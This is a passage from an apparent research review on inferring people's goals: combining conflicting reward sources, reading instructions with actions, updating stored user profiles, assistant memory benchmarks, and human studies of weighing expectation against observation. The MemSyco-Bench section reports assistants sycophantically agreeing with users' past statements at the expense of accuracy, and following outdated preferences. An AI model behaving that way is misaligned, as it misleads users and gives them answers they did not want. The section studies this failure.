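Suppose the observer starts with a flat prior and treats each pair of weights as the true pair plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a posterior centred on −5 and −5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows how probable it is that each flight is the best one for Alice:

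| Evidence used | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours | $9, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her statement | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Her past choices | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, multiplied | 0% | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The observer is now 92% sure of a flight that one source had ruled out and the other had made unlikely. It has also ruled out the two flights it had strong evidence for.

Bayes' rule would give the best estimate, −5 and −5, if both noise models were right. But under those models, the two sources would differ by 8 on a single weight less than once in ten million cases, so the conflict is strong evidence that the models are misspecified. The multiplication does not account for this evidence, so the width of the posterior is 0.71 whether the sources agree exactly or differ by 8.

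### Widening the posterior under conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a combination that becomes less certain when its sources conflict. They had two uses in mind. A robot might ask Alice questions to learn more, or it might act now while avoiding steps that would rule out something she could turn out to want. They ask for four properties:

- If each source may be wrong about some features, the result should include reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other.
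- It should include the intermediate trade-offs, such as valuing an hour at $1 when the sources imply $9 and 11 cents.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the result should lead to it too.
- The behaviour that each source favours should come up about equally often, even if one source uses larger numbers.

None of the tested methods fully has all four properties, because the first and third conflict. The more an observer trusts what its sources agree on, the less it can allow for mistakes they share.

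Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviour instead of weights:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths. A share b of them comes from an agent that pursues the first reward, and the rest come from one that pursues the second.
3. Use IRL to find a single reward function that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat, and collect the reward functions.

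If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, all the simulated paths show it, and every reward function in the collection leads to it. If they lead to different behaviours, the reward functions in the collection produce behaviours ranging from one to the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that following any reward function in the collection is no worse for Alice, on average, than following the worse of the two original rewards.

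For the four flights, MIRD would give about 50% to the $1 flight, 50% to the $9 flight and almost nothing to the two in between. It keeps both well-supported options but leaves out the compromise. It can also find strange reward functions. When half the simulated choices are the cheapest flight and half are the shortest, the only weights that explain the mixture reward spending both more money and more time. This is harmless while Alice has only these four flights, but a robot using those weights would pick a 20-hour flight for $20 if one were available.

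A variant called MIRD-IF fixes part of this problem. In step 2, it also simulates agents whose weights come partly from one source and partly from the other. One such agent gives a dollar and an hour equal weight and would usually take the $2 flight, so the compromise is possible again.

The drawback of MIRD-IF is extra caution where the sources agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated cook who can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. In one source, cake is worth 3 and pasta 1. In the other, toast is worth 3 and pasta 1. Neither source alone would lead the cook to make pasta. With MIRD, the cook makes dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. With MIRD-IF, the cook leaves the flour alone, because Alice might want neither cake nor toast. That is right if each source is wrong about a different dish, but otherwise it wastes time.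 If both sources are wrong about pasta, MIRD will use up the flour that Alice needed.

Multiplying Gaussians can also be too cautious when the sources agree. In another test, both sources favoured cake, one with a value of 1 and the other with about 0.1. The product has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a 22% probability that Alice dislikes cake, so the cook did not make any. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the cook made cake.

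MIRD and MIRD-IF were also the least sensitive to the scale of the rewards. When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake at between 0.01 and 0.7, adding the two rewards always led the cook to make toast. With MIRD, the cook more often stopped at dough, although it sometimes did nothing. These tests all used one tiny simulated kitchen, and none measured how well the combined rewards work for asking questions.

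### Reading an instruction together with actions

A stated objective and observed behaviour are worth combining because they often leave different ambiguities about an agent's goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two data sources can rule out reward functions that the other cannot, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone. It adds that most sources of data about rewards leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

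Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant, CLIPS, for a maze where a person needs keys to reach one of four gems. The person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a plan for both of them, acts on one part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of its important steps:

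P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × Πₜ P(wordsₜ | plan) × P(actionₜ | plan)

A planner computes the probability of each action using the softmax rule. To compute the probability of the words, the program lists the steps the person might have wanted to mention, and a language model estimates how likely someone is to express those steps in those words. Only one of the red keys fits both the request and the direction the person is walking, so CLIPS fetches that one. If the person asks for one red key but the plan needs two, CLIPS brings both.

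The last term covers only the person's actions. If CLIPS treated its own behaviour as part of the plan, it would infer from having stood still that the person's goal required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 problems in a simulated home, where the person might set out three plates and ask for "the forks and knives". The table shows the average probability given to the true goal:

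| Evidence used | Maze | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |
| Instructions only | 55% | 37% |
| Both | 74% | 63% |

In the maze, 100 people gave the true goal an average probability of 67%, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with CLIPS's. Plans based on instructions alone took 26% longer to reach the goal than CLIPS's plans, and plans based on actions alone took 68% longer.

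The instructions in these problems are vague or incomplete, but they come from the same plan as the actions. If someone asked for a key to one gem and walked toward another, CLIPS would multiply two likelihoods that favour different goals, as in the flight example.

Later methods mostly share this assumption. Hwang and colleagues use a demonstration to complete a vague instruction such as "Stay away". With the completed instructions, 71% of the quantities the language model marked as relevant were relevant, compared with 53% with the vague instructions and 79% with clear ones. The method has no step for handling a demonstration that contradicts its instruction. Ying and colleagues use language to set up the possible goals and the rules of the environment, and treat only the actions as evidence, so behaviour cannot correct a false description.

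*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) observes that work on ambiguous instructions, including CLIPS, relies entirely on the words and actions the observer already has. The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* can also ask. It scores each possible action by how well it suits the likely goals and the stated preferences, and adds the scores with adjustable weights. In 967 simulated meals, the robot made these errors and guesses:

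| Method | Mistakes per meal | Share of steps at which its best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with stated preferences only | 13.1 | 56% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| Both, without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Both, with questions | 4.1 | 75% |

Combining words and actions prevented most of the mistakes but hardly improved the robot's guesses about the dish. Those guesses improved when the robot asked questions, roughly two per meal. The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and their stated preferences always fitted the dish. The test therefore does not show how the robot would respond to a cook who asks for something healthy and then picks up chocolate.

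How far an observer should read beyond the literal words also depends on the speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three language models on incomplete instructions. When the speaker expected listeners to fill in missing details from context, the models did so between 89% and 98% of the time. When the speaker meant the instructions literally, feedback showed that filling in details was often wrong, but GPT still did it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude stayed at 92%. An observer interpreting instructions needs to learn about the speaker as well as the goal, just as an observer of actions may need to infer β.

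## Keeping and revising a stored profile of one person

An observer can store the posterior from a regular guest's last visit and use it as the prior for the next one. If the guest's tastes never change, updating on ten choices one visit at a time gives the same answer as updating on all ten together, because the log likelihood ratios have the same sum.

Tastes do change, however, so yesterday's posterior describes what the guest wanted yesterday. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, add a step for this. In this report's terms, with wₜ for what the person wants at meeting t and oₜ for what the observer sees there, their update is:

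P(wₜ | o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(oₜ | wₜ) × Σ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁) × P(wₜ₋₁ | o₁…oₜ₋₁)

The last term is the old posterior, and the term before it is the probability that the person moved from one preference to another since the last meeting. Summing over every preference the person might have had before gives today's prior. Baker and colleagues used the same method for agents that switch goals partway through a path.

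### A chance of change between meetings

Suppose a profile gives a probability of 0.95 to preference A and 0.05 to preference B, which is odds of 19 to 1 in favour of A. The person then makes several choices, each four times as likely if they prefer B. An observer who rules out change divides the odds by 4 after each choice. An observer who allows a 10% chance of switching before each choice first calculates the probability that the person now prefers A, then divides the corresponding odds by 4. For the first choice, that probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

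| Choices favouring B | Belief in A, no change allowed | Belief in A, 10% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Ruling out change makes a greater difference after a long history. If an observer starts at even odds and sees 20 choices that each favour A by 4 to 1, an observer who rules out change needs 20 equally strong choices favouring B to get back to even odds. If the observer instead allows a 10% chance that the person has switched since the previous choice, belief in A levels off at 0.96 however often the person chooses A, and two choices favouring B are enough to make B more likely.

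This observer also reacts more to slips, which is a drawback. If the person still prefers A and chose differently only once, 0.83 is a better answer than 0.61. The chance of change, like β, is an assumption about the person, and it can be too high or too low. It should also depend on the time between meetings. If the chance is 10% a month, a belief of 0.95 falls to 0.62 after six months without contact and to 0.53 after a year. It falls toward 0.5 because this model treats switches in both directions as equally likely. A more realistic model would move an old profile gradually toward the population prior for new users.

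*Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on how often a surprising choice signals a lasting change. In a set of Amazon book ratings, people who gave a low rating to a genre they usually rated highly went on to rate it 4 or 5 out of 5 within their next ten interactions in 64% of cases, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating is therefore only weak evidence of a change in taste.

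The figure varies between people and between kinds of behaviour. Among users with at least two such low ratings, the middle half returned to high ratings after 50% to 80% of those low ratings, although part of this spread is due to chance. When people used a movie tag that was new to them, they used it again later 63% of the time, compared with 77% for tags they had used before. For communities on a question-and-answer site, the figures were 55% and 88%.

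### Counting the log twice

An observer who keeps both a profile and the log it was built from can easily count the same evidence twice, as the waiter did with the sales record.

Suppose the observer in the example started with even odds, so the log alone supports A by 19 to 1. Using the profile as a prior and the log as new evidence counts the log twice and gives odds of 361 to 1. After two choices favouring B, this observer still gives A a probability of 0.96, whereas the correct probability, assuming no chance of change, is 0.54. If the observer also saves each result as the new profile and rereads the log before every meeting, its confidence in A will keep growing even if the person does nothing.

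The observer can avoid counting the same choices twice by combining the profile only with choices made since the last update, or by ignoring the profile and recomputing everything from the full log.

The mistake can also happen within a profile. *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of stored memories: a user joined a swimming club, prefers swimming classes with a supportive environment, and tends to choose low-pressure exercise. If all three came from one conversation, an observer who treated them as separate evidence of a relaxed attitude to sport would count that conversation three times. QUMem stores the lines of dialogue that support each memory, so an observer can check for this overlap.

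A question can make a preference more important without being evidence for it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user who likes gardening asks for a weekend activity. The request makes the preference relevant, but doesn't make it more likely that the user enjoys gardening.

### Beliefs written as records

In most of this research, the agent whose goals matter is a user, and the observer is an assistant that runs on a language model. HabitusMem gives the assistant a short list of beliefs about the user. A separate language model, the writer, reads the history and the current request and produces these beliefs as text records with four fields. The table uses a case in which a user asks the assistant to buy dog food without naming a brand:

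| Field | Example | Counterpart in the Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The brand is ZIWI | Something the user may want |
| Evidence | Messages 291, 296 and 299 | The observations that support it |
| Scope | Always, or only for the current stock | The situations in which it predicts the user's choices |
| Status | Active, superseded or retracted | Whether it has changed since |

The resemblance to Bayes' rule is deliberate, but Lu and colleagues use the equation only to decide what a record should contain. The writer does not calculate probabilities. An assistant can identify three messages that support a claim, but it cannot determine whether the claim's probability is 0.8 or 0.99.

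The status field can also record what a probability cannot, that the assistant should no longer use a preference even though it may still be true. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture more than colonial styles.

For every new request, HabitusMem's writer produces records from the raw log instead of updating an earlier posterior, and the assistant sees only those records. This avoids combining an old profile with the log it was built from, but it takes more computation and limits how much of the log the writer can read. On PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 questions about simulated users, the writer read only the beginning of each history, so the records could not reflect later changes.

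The table compares HabitusMem with other ways of giving an assistant memory. VitaBench 2.0 contains 771 delivery, travel and local service tasks, each attempted four times. Among existing memory systems, Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and A-MEM stores linked notes.

| Memory | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2 accuracy, DeepSeek | VitaBench average reward, Qwen | VitaBench average reward, DeepSeek |
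|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 26.6% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Summary of the history | 48.4% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mem0 | 47.0% | 41.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| A-MEM | 48.9% | 40.8% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 0.34 | 0.31 |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems, using records about a sixtieth as long as the full history. The full history gave higher accuracy on PersonaMem-v2, where the assistant chooses from a list of answers, but HabitusMem scored higher with both models when the assistant wrote its own answer.

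Most of the improvement on PersonaMem-v2 came from choosing beliefs that suited the request. When Lu and colleagues hid the request from the writer, accuracy fell to 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek. Removing the training examples on how to revise beliefs made little difference, raising accuracy by less than a percentage point with Qwen and lowering it by about one with DeepSeek. These results are therefore not evidence that the writer follows changing preferences well.

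A correct record also doesn't guarantee a correct response. Lu and colleagues wrote ten test histories in which a user withdrew a preference. The writer marked the withdrawal in all ten, but the assistant respected it in only one history with Qwen and two with DeepSeek. When a newer preference had replaced an older one, each assistant answered nine of ten questions correctly.

### Holding an interpretation back

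A short written profile can record one explanation of a user's behaviour before the evidence rules out others. Kim and colleagues describe a fantasy fan who gives a fantasy drawing guide 3 out of 5. The user may be losing interest in fantasy or may simply not like drawing guides. A table of posterior probabilities can keep both explanations, but adding only "losing interest in fantasy" to the profile leaves out the second. Later the user gives a fantasy novel 5 and another drawing guide 3, which supports the second explanation.

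Their system, UAPM, keeps three documents for each user:

- The Profile contains well-supported claims, and it is the only document used to make predictions.
- The Buffer contains possible interpretations, with the evidence for and against each.
- The Rulebook records how much evidence this particular user's behaviour should provide before a claim enters the Profile.

UAPM's Rulebook serves a similar purpose to estimating a separate β and chance of change for each user, but UAPM does not estimate how likely each interpretation is. During training, a second model with access to the user's later behaviour guided decisions about what to store.

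Waiting to revise the profile does no harm while the best guess stays the same. In the example with preferences A and B, both observers still favour A after one choice for B, so an assistant that needs only a best guess can leave the profile alone. After two choices for B, an observer who allows for change favours B, and an assistant that is still waiting will get the next prediction wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested UAPM on book ratings, movie tags and written answers to users' questions. They also looked separately at the predictions that followed a surprising event, such as a low rating for a favourite genre:

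| Predictions | Method | Rating error (lower is better) | Tag accuracy | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | UAPM | 0.580 | 53.1% | 0.416 |
| All | UAPM without the Buffer | 0.590 | 48.6% | 0.390 |
| After a surprise | UAPM | 0.687 | 49.7% | 0.423 |
| After a surprise | UAPM without the Buffer | 0.719 | 46.2% | 0.366 |

The Buffer helped more after surprises than it did overall for ratings and answers, but slightly less for tags. The result for ratings and answers is what one would expect if the Buffer prevents hasty conclusions. Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

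UAPM seldom moved interpretations directly from the Buffer into the Profile. On the book data, it added 942 interpretations to the Buffer and moved only 21, while 739 were still there at the end. More often, it cited a Buffer entry as evidence for some other change to the Profile. With at most 105 interactions per user, most of the uncertainty was never resolved.

### Waiting for the question

QUMem also delays its conclusions, but for every preference rather than only the doubtful ones. It divides conversations into episodes and extracts memories of facts, preferences and the general principles behind the user's decisions, keeping each memory's position in time. It works out what the user currently wants only when a question arrives. One language model then lists what the assistant needs to know, a second plans the searches, and a third interprets the results together, including how a preference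 has changed.

The system can store both an old preference and a new one without choosing between them in advance. But it may have extracted the wrong information from the conversation, or a search may miss the newer preference.

Wang and colleagues tested QUMem on PersonaMem, an earlier question set than the one used for HabitusMem. With GPT-4o-mini, QUMem answered 61.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.0% for Mem0, the best of the three other systems. Its lead was about ten points on questions about how a preference had evolved, but only about three on questions about the latest preference. Replacing the three-model process used at question time lowered overall accuracy to 54.5%.

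KnowU-Bench requires a phone assistant to act on a user's habits. QUMem completed 17.4% of its tasks and Mem0 completed 12.8%. Inferring a preference is easier than carrying out a whole task that depends on it.

### When memory has too much influence

An assistant with a good profile can still give it too much weight. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In its tests, the pressure to agree comes from something the user said in the past.

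Three of their five tasks concern the user's goals, and the other two concern facts. The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first with the whole conversation and then with seven memory systems:

| Task | Subject | Example | Whole conversation | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual scope control | Goals | A user who usually wants the cheapest travel is now travelling with tired parents | 79% | 28–83% |
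| Valid memory selection | Goals | A user who disliked music theory has since asked to study chord progressions | 78% | 51–78% |
| Personalized memory use | Goals | A user who likes slow, realistic dramas asks for a film | 60% | 35–58% |
| Objective fact judgment | Facts | A user who associates Australia with Sydney asks for its capital | 62% | 56–63% |
| Memory–evidence conflict | Facts | A user likes a familiar product, but the evidence favours another | 60% | 1–84% |

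The right weight for memory differs between the two groups. A user's associations with Australia are not evidence about its capital, so the assistant should ignore them. DeepSeek answered 74% of the factual questions correctly without memory, more than it did with any memory system. Such errors are a problem for an assistant, but they are weak evidence of how well it can infer goals.

In the tasks about goals, past behaviour is relevant, and the assistant has to decide how far it applies. The user's habit of choosing cheap travel is good evidence about a solo trip but weaker for a trip with parents. In the music example, the later request should outweigh the older dislike. When given the whole conversation, DeepSeek followed an outdated preference 16% of the time, compared with 22% to 49% when using the memory systems.

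The assistant often had the right information and still chose wrongly. In the tests of outdated preferences with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the assistant answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but 26% when it retrieved both the old and the new. With A-MEM, which retrieved both in nearly every case, the assistant was right 24% of the time. An old preference should have little effect once the user has clearly replaced it.

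Telling the assistant to be careful with memory did not solve the problem. With the whole conversation available, a general warning raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with factual evidence. But it lowered accuracy on personalized requests by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system, because it reduced the influence of useful and misleading memories alike. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four settings tested.

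### Conflicts that the record cannot settle

Some conflicts between stored memories can't be resolved from the record. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 such cases. Each case has a set of memories about an invented person and an ordinary request that leaves out the information needed to choose between the conflicting memories.

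They scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, expressing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. Two language models judged the responses. The table gives the average total out of 20 from each judge, across five models:

| Type of conflict | Cases | What is unknown | First judge | Second judge |
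|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference depends on context | 193 | Which context applies now | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Sources disagree | 227 | Which source to trust | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Behaviour keeps reversing | 121 | Whether the current phase will last | 10.8 | 10.1 |

A simple chance of change does not fully account for these conflicts. If a person prefers phone calls at work and text messages at home, an observer who tracks a single preference will wrongly conclude that it has changed each time the person moves between the two. The profile also needs to record the context, as the scope field in HabitusMem does.

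An observer needs a different model for someone who repeatedly starts and abandons an exercise routine. If the person's preference has a 50% chance of switching between one meeting and the next, the observer's prior returns to even odds before every meeting, however clear the last choice was. The history of reversals is the evidence for that high chance, so a system that keeps only the latest preference deletes the evidence and makes the person's preference look stable.

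When a user's behaviour reversed, models described the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but they scored only 0.7 to 1.0 for suitable confidence and about 0.7 for asking useful questions. A model could report that the user had abandoned three routines and still recommend a fourth as if it would last.

Memory systems often lost some of the conflicting information before it reached the assistant. Letta, which lets a language model manage its own stored memory, preserved the full conflict in 92% of cases, compared with 69% for Mem0, 47% for A-MEM and 46% for MemOS. An assistant that receives only one of two conflicting insurance rules can follow it with no sign that the other exists.

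Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as trusting the latest behaviour, the most common preference or a preferred type of source. These rules always give an answer, even when the evidence does not support one. When preferences depended on context, two or more tied for most common in 28% of cases.

In their alternative, the language model first chooses how to respond. It can commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask a question, verify a source, wait, or suggest something easy to reverse. This improved confidence and the use of questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, but Gemini 3.1 Pro asked fewer useful questions and gained little overall. Every case was designed to have no clear answer, so the benchmark does not show whether these assistants would hedge too much when there is one.

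### Preferences remembered but not used

The opposite failure is to store a preference and then ignore it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy in an email that the assistant is polishing. The memory system stores the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, the assistant recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

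Feng and colleagues tested each of 1,000 preferences in two ways to separate forgetting from failing to use a memory. One test asked about the preference directly, such as whether the user has seasonal allergies. The other gave a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. A language model judged whether the response reflected the preference better than a response written without memory. This comparison may undercount successes when ordinary advice already suits the user.

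The best of 16 systems used only about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. When users had stated their preferences directly, GPT-4o recalled 99% of them but acted on only 38% of those it recalled. Averaged over all the ways users revealed their preferences, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% of the preferences it remembered. Adding Mem0 raised this to 55%, so organising the history can help an assistant both remember and use it.

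Thirteen of the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so these rates may understate what newer models can do. But each preference appeared in only one relevant passage, with little competing evidence, and Feng and colleagues expect the gap to be wider with real users, whose histories are less tidy.

Recall also depended on how users revealed a preference. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of preferences that users stated directly, 80% of those it had to infer from a conversation on a related topic, and only 49% of those that, like the peanut allergy in the email, users mentioned in passing during another task.

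On average, assistants used health preferences least. They used preferences about therapy and emotions second least, although they recalled these best. Connecting a pollen allergy to a picnic takes more reasoning than recommending a favourite cuisine, and missing the connection can have worse consequences.

Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which an assistant using Mem0 remembered a preference but did not act on it. They first added the original conversation to the task, and then a direct statement of the preference:

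| What fixed the response | Share of cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the original conversation | 31% | The memory search had not found it |
| Stating the preference directly | 53% | The assistant had not recognised the preference in the conversation |
| Neither | 16% | The assistant did not apply a preference it had been given |

When users had stated the preference directly, failed searches were the largest cause, at 49%. A search based on similarity can miss a remark about hay fever when the user asks for a picnic plan, because the two are not much alike. Giving memory more weight would not help in those cases, because the assistant did not have the preference when it wrote its response.

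## How people weigh expectation against observation

When people infer someone's goals, they can give too much or too little weight to what they already know about that person. An assistant makes the first mistake if it keeps recommending what a user used to like, and the second if it overlooks an allergy it has on record. To find out whether people make these mistakes about each other, researchers have to measure how much weight a person gives to prior knowledge and to observed behaviour.

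### A measure of weighting

The economist David Grether (1980) introduced such a measure in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, where people judged which of two cages a sample of balls had come from. Applied to goals, it is:

log reported odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The researcher collects many judgements and finds the values of a and b that fit them best. Bayes' rule corresponds to a = b = 1. If a is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand. If b is below 1, they learn too little from what they see.

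Suppose earlier visits give odds of 4 to 1 that a guest wants tea, and the guest then does something four times as likely for a coffee drinker. The prior and the evidence cancel, so the probability of tea should be 0.50. With a = 0.5, the prior odds shrink from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the person answers 0.33. The table adds a second case, in which the behaviour favours coffee by 16 to 1:

| Observer | Probability of tea, evidence 4 to 1 against | Probability of tea, evidence 16 to 1 against |
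|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Underweights the prior (a = 0.5, b = 1) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Underweights behaviour (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Underweights both (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When the prior and the evidence are equally strong but favour different goals, someone who underweights both equally still gives the right answer. To detect this underweighting, researchers need cases in which the prior and the evidence differ in strength.

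### Weak updating or an erratic agent

Grether knew what was in the cages, so he could calculate the exact likelihood ratio. With an agent, the ratio depends on what the observer believes about that agent. Under the softmax rule, each step toward the coffee jar adds β to the log odds of coffee, so b and β affect the answer only through their product. An observer who thinks guests are fairly reliable (β = 1) but gives behaviour half its proper weight (b = 0.5) will put tea at 60% after two steps. An observer who thinks guests are more erratic (β = 0.5) and applies Bayes' rule correctly will reach the same answer. Only the first has made an error of reasoning, though the second's belief about guests may be false.

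A researcher can separate them by asking each observer three questions:

1. Before the guest moves, how likely is it that they want tea?
2. How likely is a guest who wants coffee to step toward the coffee jar, and how likely is one who wants tea?
3. Now that the guest has taken two such steps, how likely is tea?

The first observer answers 73% to the first part of the second question, and the second observer answers 62%. Applying Bayes' rule to each observer's own answers gives 35% for tea for the first observer and 60% for the second, so the report of 60% is consistent only with the second observer's beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-4o, but none of the experiments on people described below asked all three questions.

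The same problem affects a. For example, the better fit with flattened word frequencies in Block Words could also mean that people gave the frequencies too little weight.

Many experiments also record only which goal a person picks. If people sometimes guess or press the wrong button, the estimates of a and b will both be too low, so the ratio between them is more informative than either value alone.

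### Guessing an action from an unfinished film

In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) varied expectation and evidence separately in four experiments, each with 30 people. In the first, people watched films of a hand about to lift, rotate or move a block. Each film stopped before the action was complete, and the viewer pressed a key to identify the action.

The clear films ran for 1,880 milliseconds after the hand began to move, and the test films ran for 1,480, 1,560 or 1,640 milliseconds. In the first session, the films showed three actions equally often. In the second, one action made up 55% of the clear films and the other two about 22% each. The test films, which came in separate blocks between the clear ones, still showed the three actions equally often, so any preference for the frequent action must have carried over from the clear films.

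The other experiments used the same design with different intentions:

- For a larger goal, the hand made three movements in a row to build one of three shapes, and one shape was more common than the others. The viewer had to identify the last movement.
- For a simple social intention, two players took turns. Moving a block to the centre was cooperative, and rotating it in place was not. The second player usually did whatever the first had done, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.
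- For a larger social goal, the players arranged three blocks in a line, and whether a move was cooperative depended on the arrangement it produced. The second player again favoured tit-for-tat.

The table shows how often people were right after this training, first when the true intention was the likely one and then when it was an unlikely one:

| Intention | Shortest films | Middle length | Longest test films |
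|---|---|---|---|
| Simple act on an object | 57% and 38% | 69% and 62% | 96% and 91% |
| Larger goal with objects | 65% and 41% | 78% and 62% | 99% and 93% |
| Simple social intention | 65% and 42% | 75% and 66% | 96% and 87% |
| Larger social goal | 64% and 36% | 76% and 56% | 97% and 80% |

In the first experiment, the gap was 19 percentage points with the shortest films and 4 with the longest. In the last, it was 28 and 17. Chambon and colleagues found that expectations had a significantly stronger effect for larger goals than for simple acts, and for social intentions than for non-social ones. They conclude that people rely more on expectation when the film shows less and when the intention is more abstract. A movement is weaker evidence about an abstract intention because more such intentions could explain it. Someone who takes hold of a bottle may want to refill a guest's glass or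 to take the bottle away from a guest who has had enough.

### What the shrinking gap means

The gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely intentions can shrink with longer films even if people give their expectations the same weight. Suppose an expectation doubles the odds of one of two intentions, and people choose each answer as often as its posterior probability. If the film favours neither intention, they will be right 67% of the time when the likely intention is true and 33% when the unlikely one is. If the film favours the true intention by 20 to 1, the figures are 98% and 91%. Bayes' rule with a and b fixed therefore predicts that the gap will fall from 33 points to 7.

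Under the same assumption about how people choose, the hit rates imply how much the expectation multiplied the odds of the likely intention over an unlikely one:

| Intention | Shortest films | Middle length | Longest test films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple act on an object | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Larger goal with objects | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Simple social intention | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Larger social goal | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

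By this estimate, people did not rely less on their expectations as the films got longer. They relied on them more when judging larger goals, as Chambon and colleagues found, but hardly more when judging social intentions than non-social ones. The wider gap in the social experiments may have arisen because those films were harder to judge. Even before training, people judged the longest social test films correctly about 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 94% to 97% for the non-social ones, which left more room for an expectation to change the answer.

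These estimates are rough because they come from averages over 30 people, and a small change in a hit rate near 100% alters them a lot. If the hit rate for the likely larger goal had been one percentage point lower with the longest films, the estimate of 2.8 would have been 2.0.

In the first experiment's clear films, the likely action was 2.5 times as common as each of the others. A factor of 1.6 corresponds to a = 0.5, or half the full weight. The right weight depends on what people believed about the test blocks. People who assumed that the frequencies carried over should have used the full 2.5, while those who noticed that the three actions were equally common in the test blocks should have given expectation no weight. The experiment therefore shows that people combine expectation with observation, but not whether they give expectation too much weight or too little.

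### Inference or a habit of response

A person who has pressed one key more often than the others may press it again when in doubt, without inferring anything about the actor. The first experiment cannot rule this out, because the likely action was always assigned to the same key. Viewers also became faster at reporting that action in the clear films, where they were right about 97% of the time and hardly needed an expectation. They could have been faster because they were more prepared to press that key, as well as because they expected the action more strongly.

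In the other three experiments, a habit of pressing one key would not have produced the effect, because each shape could result from different sequences of movements and every movement was equally common. In the social experiments, cooperation and its opposite were also equally common, so a viewer had to consider what the first player had done. The effect was at least as large as in the first experiment.

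*Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2017) added a further control to prevent participants from preparing a button press while watching. The screen showed which button stood for which action only after each film ended, and the sides changed at random. The 18 participants were still more often right about the likely intention, especially with short films. The effect was again larger for larger goals and for social intentions.

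Guessing is harder to rule out. Viewers might judge by the movement alone when it is clear and name the intention they already expected when it is not. This would produce much the same average hit rates as combining expectation and movement on every film. Asking viewers for probabilities would help tell the two strategies apart, because a viewer who combines both sources should be less confident when a fairly clear movement contradicts a strong expectation.

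People had some of these expectations before the training. In the last of the 2011 experiments, when tit-for-tat was no more common than the alternatives, people watching the shortest films were right about tit-for-tat moves 53% of the time and about other moves 44% of the time. Chambon and colleagues attribute this gap to what people already expect of social exchanges. About 9 points of the 28-point gap after training were therefore present before it.

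People can also learn expectations that depend on the setting. *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding before and beyond the Unfolding of Movement* (2024) describes experiments in which an actor picked up food either to eat it or to offer it to someone, with one intention more likely for each plate colour. When later films stopped while the hand was still forming its grip, adults and children tended to choose the intention associated with the plate's colour. A general preference for one answer would not produce this pattern, because the favoured answer changed with the plate.

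### What brain imaging adds

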